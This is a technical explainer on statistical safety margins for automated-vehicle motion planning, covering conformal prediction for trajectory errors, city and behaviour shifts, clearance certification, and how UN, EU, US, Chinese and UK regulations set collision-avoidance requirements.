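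### From recorded errors to a margin

The method works with any predictor:

1. Set aside recorded drives that the predictor did not train on.
2. In each drive, measure the distance between where the predictor placed a road user, say two seconds ahead, and where that person or vehicle actually went.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This is the margin.
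5. Add the margin to the required clearance.

With 999 errors and 99 per cent coverage, the margin is the 990th smallest error, since 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. Suppose that error is 1.8 m and the specification requires 1.5 m of clearance from pedestrians. The planner must then stay at least 3.3 m from the predicted position. If the pedestrian is within 1.8 m of that position, the true clearance is at least 1.5 m.

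The proof works by ranking the next error by size together with the 999 old ones. If the next error is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, it has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being no larger than the margin. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so a poor predictor gets a larger margin but the same coverage.

It does assume that the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. Errors from independent drives under the same conditions meet this assumption, but successive errors from one drive are too alike, so step 2 takes only one from each drive.

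High coverage requires a lot of data. For 99 per cent coverage, a developer needs at least 99 drives, and with exactly 99 the margin equals the largest error among them. For a miss rate of one in a million, the minimum is 999,999 drives. Conformal prediction therefore has much the same mileage problem as counting crashes.

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used the method to steer a simulated car through an intersection with four pedestrians. They accepted a 5 per cent risk of violating the required clearance and divided it equally among 30 time steps, or 0.17 per cent each. At that risk level, calibrating on 1,500 recorded trajectories made the margin at each step equal to the second-largest prediction error. The car violated the clearance in one of 100 runs.

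That result supports the method, but it isn't a pure test of the theorem. The runs lasted 60 steps, but the team accounted for only 30 because they had too few recordings. They also let the planner break the clearance rule slightly when it found no other solution.

### What 99 per cent coverage refers to

The 99 per cent is an average over new cases and possible calibration sets of old errors. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) notes that, strictly, each new prediction would need a fresh calibration set. A developer reuses one set, and its errors may happen to be unusually small. With 999 errors in the set, there is a 46 per cent chance that the true coverage is below 99 per cent and a 5 per cent chance that it is below 98.4 per cent.

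*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows the effect on 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. The predictor assumed constant speed and direction for six seconds. Across 1,000 random calibration sets of 1,000 errors each, with a target of 90 per cent, coverage averaged 90.1 per cent, but only 55 per cent of the sets reached the target. Using a slightly higher rank makes a shortfall less likely. In the example with 999 errors, the 995th smallest gives at least 95 per cent confidence that coverage is 99 per cent or better. On nuScenes, a correction of this kind for 90 per cent confidence increased the average margin from 24.0 to 24.8 m.

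The 24 m margin applies to a crude prediction six seconds ahead and is useless on a city street. At half a second ahead, the margin was about 1 m. Planners that update several times a second can rely mostly on the short-term margins and correct the rest of the plan later.

### From errors per prediction to collisions per hour

Cars with the same 99 per cent prediction margin can have very different crash rates, depending on how often a miss leads to a collision. A car that tracks 20 road users and updates ten times a second makes 720,000 predictions an hour, of which 7,200 may fall outside the margin. Nearly all of these misses do no harm, because the road user moved away from the car or was never near its path, or because the next update corrected the plan in time. The car would crash about every 139 hours if one miss in a million led to a collision, and about every 139,000 hours if one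 in a billion did.

Misses also cluster. A 1 per cent miss rate could come from every driver being unpredictable 1 per cent of the time or from one driver in 100 being unpredictable all the time, and the second is far more dangerous.

A developer can instead seek coverage for a whole drive. Dividing a 1 per cent risk equally among the 36,000 updates in an hour allows each update a risk of one in 3.6 million, which would take about 3.6 million calibration drives. Rahaman and colleagues avoid dividing the risk by recording only the largest scaled error in each drive, for any road user at any time, so 99 drives are enough for 99 per cent coverage. But the margin has to cover the worst moment of nearly every drive, and one drive in 100 may still contain a larger error.

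### A new city

When a developer moves a fleet to a new city, prediction errors from the old city may no longer be exchangeable with those from the new one. How much this matters depends on the predictor. The constant-speed predictor ignores the map, so its 90th-percentile error barely changed between Boston (23.9 m) and Singapore (23.7 m).

Learned predictors use the map, and their errors rise when the road layout is unfamiliar. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divided about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion data so that the test scenes had unfamiliar road layouts. Four learned models' errors in the final predicted position rose by between 8 and 37 per cent, although the new layouts were mostly simple, straight roads. A small model without map data improved by 5 per cent but was still much less accurate than the learned models, so discarding the map does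 not solve the problem.

They also held out the scenes most relevant to safety. The learned models' predicted paths came within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path 21 to 45 per cent more often in these scenes than in familiar ones. Average position error rose less for most models, so a developer who tracked only that figure would underestimate the problem.

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, compared 24 datasets and found that models trained on one often fail to generalize to others. Their measure of similarity between datasets correlates strongly with how well a model transfers, so developers could use it to identify likely transfer problems before launch. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) presents a detector that looks for differences from the training data while the predictor is running, and tests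 it on cities missing from that data and on manoeuvres deliberately removed from it.

A developer can also enlarge the margin in advance. If moving to another city shifts errors by at most 2 m, adding 2 m to the margin restores the coverage, but the 2 m bound needs justification. Rahaman and colleagues reduce the allowance by tying it to something the car can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic traffic for the current density, the planner calibrates on this traffic, and a further allowance covers the difference between synthetic and real traffic. In a crowd simulator, this method led to fewer violations than a margin calibrated once. It would not help with a change that the chosen quantity doesn't reflect, such as a local habit of turning left just as the light goes green.

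### A rare manoeuvre inside a good average

Even in the same city, coverage can also fail for particular kinds of events. Suppose 97 per cent of recorded cases are ordinary driving, with 99.9 per cent coverage, and 3 per cent are sudden cut-ins, with 70 per cent coverage. Overall coverage is the promised 99 per cent, but the margin fails in 30 per cent of cut-ins.

In real driving data from nuScenes, for example, a margin of 20.3 m calibrated to cover 90 per cent of vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9 per cent of turning vehicles. Adding 8 m for this change and a correction for the limited sample raised the margin to 31.1 m and coverage to 91.8 per cent.

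The usual remedy is to calibrate separately for each group. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) trains one model on all the data, then calibrates it separately for groups such as manoeuvre types. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) does the same for driving scenarios and finds that lane changes and intersections need much larger regions.

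Each group then needs its own data, with at least 99 cases for 99 per cent coverage, and that many cases of wrong-way driving are hard to collect. The car must also identify the group before setting a margin. It can recognize an intersection from the map, but a driver who is about to cut in may look just like one who isn't. If so, both belong in the same group, and the group's average coverage again hides how often the margin fails for cut-ins.

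### Drivers who react to the ego vehicle

Changing a car's safety margin can make the data used to calculate it out of date. Developers record how people behave around a car with one margin, then calculate a new margin from those recordings and install it. The car now drives differently, so people behave differently around it. Lindemann and colleagues had to assume that people's behavior does not change in this way.

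*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and a predictor that ignores this reaction. With a margin calibrated only once, coverage fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90 per cent. Because the pedestrian was moving away, leaving the predicted region was not in itself dangerous. In Song's model, drivers react in the opposite way, cutting in front of automated cars because those cars always yield. An outdated margin could then be too small to keep the cars safely apart.

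Their solution starts with a margin known to be large enough and shrinks it in rounds. In each round, the car drives 1,000 times and the developer measures the margin that would have sufficed. The next margin must cover that value plus the largest change in people's behaviour that the update could cause. Suppose the present margin is 2 m, the measured value is 1 m, and each metre of change in the margin can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 m. The next margin is 1.33 m, the measured 1 m plus half of the 0.67 m reduction. Coverage stayed at the target throughout, and the final margin was about 44 per cent larger than the margin calibrated only once.

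Binny and Dixit recalibrate without this allowance, repeating the cycle until the margin stops changing. They prove that the margin settles if each change in it causes a smaller change in the next. In simulations with two and three vehicles or robots, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. The coverage guarantee applies only once the margin has settled, so a real fleet would drive with unproven margins until then. Both methods assume that people react in proportion to what the car does. A pedestrian who decides at the last moment whether to cross can break that assumption, because a tiny change in the car's speed may reverse the decision.

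### Margins that adapt during the drive

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the margin after each outcome. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the rule

δ_next = δ_now + γ (δ_target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A smaller δ gives a larger margin. With a target of 10 per cent and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δ by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rule balances at a miss rate of 10 per cent, however traffic changes.

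The theorem guarantees average coverage over time for predictions one step ahead. In the example, if δ starts at 10 per cent, average coverage over 1,000 predictions is at least 88.9 per cent, and the shortfall shrinks as the drive continues.

This restores average coverage but does not ensure safety at any particular moment, as Rahaman and colleagues stress. A car could achieve 99 per cent coverage if its predictions were right for 99 seconds on an empty road and wrong for the one second in which a cyclist swerves. The rule also widens the margin only after a miss, so it helps when rain starts and errors grow gradually, but it does not protect against the first surprise.

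### Certifying the clearance of a chosen trajectory

All of these margins cover errors in predicting other people. A planner also needs an estimate of how much room its own trajectory will leave, and Chang and Ahmed calibrated that quantity directly in August 2026. They started by applying their geometric margin between two rectangles, which never exceeds the true distance, to trajectories chosen by PDM-Closed, an existing planner that generates 15 candidates and picks one.

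For the chosen trajectory, they calculated the smallest margin over the next four seconds twice, first using the predicted movements of other road users and then using the recorded movements. The first value minus the second is the amount by which the prediction overstated the clearance. As in ordinary conformal prediction, they took a high quantile of these differences across the calibration drives. Subtracting this quantile from the predicted margin gives the certified clearance. Because the geometric margin is a lower bound on the true distance, the certified clearance is also a lower bound, with the chosen probability.

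They measured the differences after the planner had chosen a candidate, which is essential because a planner that prefers more clearance tends to pick candidates whose clearance the predictor has overestimated. Errors measured on all 15 candidates could therefore be misleadingly small.

The predicted margin came either from a single forecast or from many sampled futures. With sampled futures, the margin was the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR accounts for how bad a violation is. For example, suppose two plans each have 100 equally likely futures and leave 2 m of clearance in 99 of them. In the remaining future, the first plan overlaps another car by 0.1 m and the second by 3 m. A chance constraint that allows violations in 2 per cent of futures accepts both plans. The worst two futures average 0.95 m of clearance for the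 first plan and −0.5 m for the second, so a rule that requires a non-negative average rejects only the second. Any plan that passes the CVaR rule also satisfies the chance constraint at the same level.

Both measures describe predicted futures, so they are wrong if the predictor is wrong. The conformal correction links them to observed outcomes.

Chang and Ahmed used 300 drives from the nuPlan dataset, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They used half of the drives for calibration and half for testing. A plan received a certificate if its certified clearance was at least zero.

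| Predicted margin | Target coverage | Correction | Measured coverage | Plans certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Average of worst 10% | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Average of worst 10% | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

CVaR made the certificates far more useful. With a single forecast, every plan gets the same 1.43 m correction, even on a quiet road. With CVaR, the prediction is already cautious, especially where the sampled futures disagree, so it needs little further correction. However, at the 90 per cent target, CVaR gave three false certificates in 150 drives, compared with one for the single forecast. A certificate was false if the planned trajectory overlapped somebody's recorded position.

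The correction also varied between cities. For the single forecast, it was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh, 0.66 m in Boston and 2.70 m in Singapore. Each figure is based on only 50 calibration drives, and a few large errors explain the Singapore value. Still, a developer who used the Pittsburgh value in Singapore would have had little basis for expecting the promised coverage.

These tests compare plans with recordings, so other road users cannot react to the planned trajectory. Chang and Ahmed also ran 50 simulated scenarios in which their margin could override the planner's choice. The average minimum clearance rose from 1.223 to 1.238 m, too little to count as an improvement, and collision scores did not change. The margin used in these simulations omitted the conformal correction, so it had no guarantee. When no candidate had a non-negative margin, the car kept its original plan. A deployed system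 would need a better fallback, since about one plan in eight received no certificate even with CVaR at the 90 per cent target.

### When one network maps sensors to trajectories

An end-to-end network may not predict other road users' motion separately, so there may be no prediction error to calibrate. If the network outputs a trajectory, the developer can still specify everything the trajectory determines, including the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and braking at each moment, how sharply it turns, and, with a map, whether it stays in its lane and stops at the line.

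The trajectory does not include the gap to other road users, so a separate detector or readable intermediate outputs must provide it. Future gaps also require a separate predictor. A network that outputs only steering and pedal commands leaves even less to check. A model of the car can turn the commands into a short path, but if they cover only the next fraction of a second, they do not show whether the car will stop.

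Chang and Ahmed's method suits end-to-end planners because it treats the planner as a black box. It needs the chosen trajectory, a predictor to estimate the clearance, and recordings to measure the error in that estimate. The predictor doesn't have to match anything inside the network. However, the planner must stay fixed between calibration and use. Retraining the network changes which trajectories it picks, so the developer has to calibrate again.

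Some developers put the specification into training instead by penalizing the network for collisions or small gaps. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this for groups of cooperating vehicles in *Unveiling Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Cooperative Learning Based Planning Strategy*. They began with a chance constraint, which caps the probability of overlap, for example at 0.001 per cent. Since the distribution of detection errors is unknown, they replaced the constraint with a required distance that grows as the detector's confidence falls. If the largest detection error is 2 m and the confidence is 0.9, the required distance increases by 0.2 m. They then used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to approximate the solution.

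The 0.001 per cent figure does not carry over to the trained network. A network trained to maximize its average reward will risk a collision when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. If a collision loses 1,000 points and squeezing through a gap gains 2 points in saved time, squeezing through raises the average reward whenever it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a collision. Raising the penalty to a million points lowers this threshold to two in a million, but training would have to include millions of such gaps to distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of three in a million. A very large penalty can also train the network to keep the vehicle parked.

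Even perfect training would balance risk and reward only for the traffic in the training data. A safety penalty can still make collisions much rarer. A developer can measure the result by freezing the network and calibrating its clearance on drives that were not used in training.

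## What regulators require

Before an automated vehicle may drive on public roads, a regulator has to decide what its manufacturer must show. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes four options. A regulator can set an overall target, such as a maximum number of deaths per hour, and leave the manufacturer to provide evidence. It can set a target for a fixed list of traffic scenarios and weight the test results by how often each scenario occurs. It can define situations in which the vehicle must not crash. Or it can prescribe how the vehicle drives, for example by fixing its following distance.

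UN Regulation 157, the first international regulation for approving an ADS, mostly defines situations in which the vehicle must not crash. The UN rules of June 2026 define few such situations and rely much more on the manufacturer's evidence.

### The cut-in threshold

Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway while a human driver stays ready to take over. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to *UN R157* (2022) on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The amendment took effect in January 2023.

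For a system like this, the riskiest situation is probably a slower car that cuts in close ahead. The original text required the system to avoid a collision whenever

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the speed difference in m/s, 6 m/s² is the braking the regulators expected, and 0.35 s covers perception and the time the brakes take to build up.

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, has a similar rule with separate values for each part of the delay. Suppose the ego vehicle closes on the other car at v_rel. It needs a time ρ to start braking, and its braking then rises steadily to the full rate β over a time τ. The gap shrinks by v_rel ρ before braking starts. Because braking averages half its full rate while it builds up, the effect is almost the same as braking fully from τ/2 later, which costs another v_rel τ/2. Full braking then takes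 v_rel²/(2β) to remove the speed difference. Adding these distances and dividing by v_rel gives the required time:

TTC = v_rel / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

The approximation overstates the distance by about 2 cm for a car. The European Commission sets ρ at 0.1 s. It sets β at 6 m/s² and τ at 0.3 s for ordinary vehicles, and β at 2.4 m/s² and τ at 0.12 s for vehicles whose passengers may be standing or not wearing seat belts. At a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the formula gives 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 s for ordinary vehicles and 3.47 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 3.63 s for the second group. Both match the Commission's published thresholds.

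| Closing speed | UN Regulation 157, original text | EU, ordinary vehicles | Gap at the EU threshold | EU, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 0.71 s | 4.0 m | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 1.18 s | 13.1 m | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 3.63 s |

A lower TTC threshold is stricter because the vehicle must avoid more of the closest cut-ins. The EU demands less of a shuttle with standing passengers because hard braking could throw them to the floor. If a car cuts in at a closing speed of 60 km/h and a TTC of 2.5 s, an ordinary robotaxi must avoid a collision, but the shuttle need not. When a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the Commission assumes that the shuttle, like the robotaxi, brakes at 6 m/s².

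Two conditions limit the duty. The Commission measures the TTC when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the ego vehicle's lane, and the duty applies only if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in. The ego vehicle can do better than this minimum by braking earlier. If the other vehicle drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it takes 0.6 s to cover the 30 cm, so an ego vehicle that starts braking when the other vehicle reaches the lane marking gains 10 m at a closing speed of 60 km/h.

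It may need this head start in bad weather, because the Commission applies the thresholds in all environmental conditions. A car that can brake at only 3 m/s² on snow needs 3.0 s at 60 km/h, nearly twice the time allowed. Its manufacturer must either make it anticipate cut-ins or exclude snow from the ODD. The manufacturer may also use parameters other than the Commission's if it documents its own assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

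The threshold is much shorter than a safe following distance. If a car at 20 m/s cuts in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, the EU formula requires the ego vehicle to avoid a collision when the gap is at least 3.3 m. With the parameters of the earlier example, RSS requires a gap of about 55 m, because it allows for the other car braking hard, whereas the EU formula assumes the car holds its speed. The regulation therefore sets a minimum for emergencies, and a vehicle that settled at 3.3 m after each cut-in would be driving very dangerously.

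### Braking vehicles, pedestrians and deaths per hour

The Commission also sets requirements for other situations:

| Situation | What the ego vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and nobody has cut in | Avoid a collision |
| A visible pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A visible cyclist crosses at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
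| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |

The first rule does not specify how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, so applying it requires an assumption, as the RSS formula does. In the earlier example, assuming that the vehicle ahead brakes like the Porsche in Weast's comparison rather than the old Honda adds 13 m to the required gap.

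The pedestrian limit of 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) is slightly below the average speeds at crossings in the IEEE working group's review, so a typical person may walk faster than the speed at which the rule strictly requires the vehicle to avoid a collision. But if the vehicle can no longer avoid hitting a faster pedestrian, it may switch to reducing the severity of the collision only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that switching makes people safer.

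The EU rule is stricter than RSS in one respect when pedestrians are hidden. RSS lets a driver assume that nobody will suddenly run out from behind a parked car. The EU rule requires the vehicle to slow down if someone does, although a car travelling at 50 km/h may still hit the person at 30 km/h. Slowing by that much removes 64 per cent of the car's kinetic energy, but the impact is still serious for a pedestrian.

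Under the Commission's rules, traffic with priority should not normally have to slow down when an automated vehicle turns or crosses at a junction. Where the automated vehicle may rely on other drivers to slow down, the Commission assumes that they react in 1.5 s and brake at no more than 3 m/s², so that they don't have to brake hard. On these assumptions, a driver travelling at 50 km/h would need 53 m to stop, a distance the car would cover in 3.8 s at constant speed.

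The same regulation gives an indicative overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. For comparison, Mattas and colleagues cite a rate for human drivers of one fatal crash per 3.4 million hours.

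Confirming the target with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer could register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type each year. A fleet of that size, with each vehicle driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years.

### Avoiding every collision in a car park

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect on 24 March 2026, amended the EU regulation but left the cut-in thresholds unchanged. Its main purpose is to let manufacturers sell unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, in which the car drives itself to and from a parking space.

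For valet parking, the amendment replaces the thresholds with a much stronger duty to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in the car's path in the direction of travel. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway could not meet this rule, but in a car park the speed limit is 30 km/h and the car can slow down or stop almost anywhere.

Even so, the car has to drive well below the limit near blind corners. With the braking values for ordinary vehicles, it needs 7.9 m to stop from 30 km/h. If someone could step out from behind a pillar 3 m ahead, it must slow to about 17 km/h.

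The duty also has limits. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance, the matching maximum speed and the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The approval authority then sets the pass and fail criteria. Vulnerable road users include crawling toddlers, so whether the duty protects all of them depends largely on how small an object the authority requires the system to detect.

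### Two simulated careful drivers

Under Regulation 157, an ADS should also avoid crashes that a careful human could have prevented. To identify these crashes, engineers can run a reference driver model, which simulates a careful driver, in the same situation as the ADS. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable. The regulation describes two such models, which can only brake and which cover cut-ins, a braking vehicle ahead, and a vehicle that leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle.

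The first is the competent and careful driver model. In a cut-in, it works in these steps:

1. The other car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane, which is more than normal wandering.
2. The simulated driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the TTC is below 2 s.
4. Braking rises over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

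Waiting to brake until the TTC falls below 2 s can be too late at high speeds. Suppose a vehicle at 30 km/h moves into the lane 100 m ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h. The TTC is 3.6 s, so the simulated driver waits. The driver brakes at 2 s and crashes, because removing a speed difference of 100 km/h at these braking values requires starting at a TTC of about 2.1 s. An attentive person would have started slowing down much earlier. The model still classes the crash as unpreventable, which excuses an ADS that crashes in the same situation.

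Mattas and colleagues designed the second model, the fuzzy safety model, to anticipate danger. "Fuzzy" means it grades a situation between safe and unsafe instead of using a single cut-off. It calculates two stopping gaps in much the same way as RSS, one for comfortable braking and one for hard braking. When the actual gap is between the two, the driver brakes gently, then harder as the gap shrinks. A second measure checks whether a crash is imminent and can raise the braking to 6 m/s².

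For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The driver behind has a reaction time of 0.75 s and can brake comfortably at 4 m/s² or hard at 6 m/s², while the car in front can brake at up to 7 m/s². With the model's 2 m margins, the driver behind does nothing if the gap is more than about 56 m and brakes at 4 m/s² if the gap is less than 28 m. At 42 m, halfway between, the driver brakes at 2 m/s².

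Mattas and colleagues compared both models with RSS and with the cut-in formula in thousands of simulated situations. The formula and the first model classed similar cut-ins as unpreventable. RSS and the fuzzy model avoided more crashes when the other car started far ahead and moved over slowly, because they reacted before the situation became an emergency. Recordings from German motorways show human drivers also reacting early. In three examples, the driver behind began to slow down a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking.

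RSS also crashed in some cases where the other three models did not. In these cases, the ego vehicle was moving much faster than a nearby car that was slowly drifting over. The ego vehicle would have passed the other car before their paths met if it had kept its speed, but under RSS it braked, and the other car hit it.

### Testing the models on 38 near-crashes

A reference driver is useful only if it drives like a careful person. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on reconstructions of 38 real near-crashes from a US study that recorded the daily driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind had to brake.

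For each event, they removed the real driver's braking, so that the car continued at a constant speed, and let one of the models take over. The other car followed its recorded path. They could then compare when the model braked with when the driver had braked.

The first model generally braked later than the people had, and crashed in three of the 38 events. The fuzzy model didn't have this problem, but it generally braked much earlier than the people. Olleja and colleagues suspect it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. They conclude that the first model does not represent a competent and careful driver, as it is supposed to, that the second seems overly careful, and that both need substantial improvement before regulators use them.

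The choice of sample probably doesn't explain the result. It contains only near-crashes, so all 38 people necessarily avoided a crash, but they came from a larger set of 685 dangerous cut-ins, of which only three ended in a crash. The selection also left out distracted drivers, which is fair when testing a model of a careful driver, and drivers who steered away, since the models cannot steer. A sample of 38 is too small to estimate how often the first model would crash in general, but its three crashes show that it can fail where ordinary people succeed.

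If the benchmark brakes too late, an automated driving system (ADS) can pass while crashing in situations that people handle. If it brakes too early, an ADS may fail for a crash that no person could have avoided, and manufacturers may respond by making their vehicles brake whenever a car in the next lane drifts slightly.

The verdict also depends on how engineers set up the simulation. Mattas and colleagues had to start each cut-in earlier than the examples in the regulation do, with the other car still driving straight. Without that extra time, a model that anticipates danger would have had nothing to react to and would have looked no better than one that doesn't. The position of the lane markings matters too, because the cut-in formula and the first model use it to determine when the manoeuvre begins. If the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, moving the markings by 20 cm changes the available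 reaction time by 0.2 s. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the gap between the cars shrinks by 3.3 m in that time.

Mattas and colleagues found that when a fast car just manages to pass before the other moves over, a small change in speed could make the difference between an unpreventable crash and a harmless pass. An authority that tests one version of a cut-in therefore learns little about a slightly different one. It needs to vary the speeds and distances, and to choose some of them without telling the manufacturer in advance.

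### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely matching sets of rules for automated driving, because countries belong to two different agreements. The rules cover every system that can perform the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), including those that need a human driver ready to take over.

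UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan, South Korea and the UK. These members use type approval, in which an authority approves a model before anyone may sell it, and they recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the US, Canada and China. GTR 26 is a template, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law.

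The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted both sets explained that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Neither set relies on a table of thresholds, but the ADS must still avoid collisions, obey traffic law and be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

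A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For car following, a manufacturer might claim that its vehicle never causes a rear-end collision in its ODD, and break this down as follows:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
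|---|---|
| The distance rule prevents collisions if its assumptions hold | A machine-checked proof |
| The brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s² | Track tests with worn tyres and hot brakes |
| Vehicles ahead rarely brake harder than 8 m/s² | Recordings of traffic |
| Perception measures the gap to within 2 per cent | Tests of the neural network on labelled drives |
| The safety filter always enforces the rule | Code inspection and simulation |

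A safety case is only as strong as its weakest claim, and a good one makes that claim easy to find. In this example, the weakest claim is almost certainly the one about perception, because its evidence covers recorded drives rather than all possible ones.

The rules also require audits of the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how the company finds, tracks and reduces risks from design until the vehicle leaves service. Manufacturers must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. After launch, they must monitor the vehicles and report collisions, driving outside the ODD and other critical events. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, add that any required follow-up reports are due within 30 days and that safety data is due every year.

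The framework also assumes that the software does not learn in the vehicle in ways that change how it drives. This is consistent with the statistical methods for certifying a learned planner, which are valid only while the planner stays fixed. It is less clear how the assumption applies to a safety margin that adapts to recent prediction errors during a drive.

The rules do not specify what counts as a competent and careful driver. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the phrase as a general comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they interpret and apply it, taking account of national differences. They could use a reference driver model, data on how a population of drivers performs, or a description of good driving behaviour. The draft does not presume that any of these is better.

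Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month from adoption, while a UN official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected January 2027. The later date is right for Regulation 185. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the parties six months to object. The regulation then enters into force, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them have objected. With 62 parties, that means 13 objections, which is very unlikely after a unanimous vote. The one-month figure may come from GTR 26, which Sandhu and colleagues expected to take effect about a month after formal notification. That date has little practical effect, since GTR 26 isn't binding until a country puts it into national law.

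### China, the United States and the United Kingdom

China voted for GTR 26 and followed it with a mandatory national standard in August 2026. In January, its representative had told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a safety case that satisfies a European authority will also satisfy the Chinese one.

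The United States also voted for GTR 26 but had no federal safety rule for ADSs in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, the national road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with existing US standards and how it would affect innovation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of a new GTR or, if it decides it cannot, to give its reasons in writing. The US vote therefore commits the government to considering the rules but not to enacting them.

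Meanwhile NHTSA has been loosening its requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency continued to pursue regulatory relief for manufacturers in the first half of the year. It has also asked to renew its incident-reporting requirement for ADSs for three more years, in a shorter form that focuses on safety-critical information. However, it is still considering safety cases. A paper it submitted to the UN working group in October, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists, proposes possible chapters on safety cases, safety management, driver competencies for an ADS and monitoring after deployment.

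The UK is closer to the UN approach. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already uses careful and competent human drivers as the standard for authorising self-driving vehicles. In May 2026, the UK proposed that the UN guidance let manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, either with a reference driver or by describing behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The UK is a member of the 1958 agreement, so if it applies Regulation 185, it will recognise other members' approvals under that regulation.

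### Fixed thresholds or safety cases

The main advantage of a threshold is that someone other than the manufacturer can check it. An authority can drive a test car in front of a robotaxi at a closing speed of 40 km/h and a time to collision of 1.3 s, and see whether the robotaxi avoids the car. The test requires no access to the vehicle's software, and different authorities can repeat it and compare manufacturers on the same scale.

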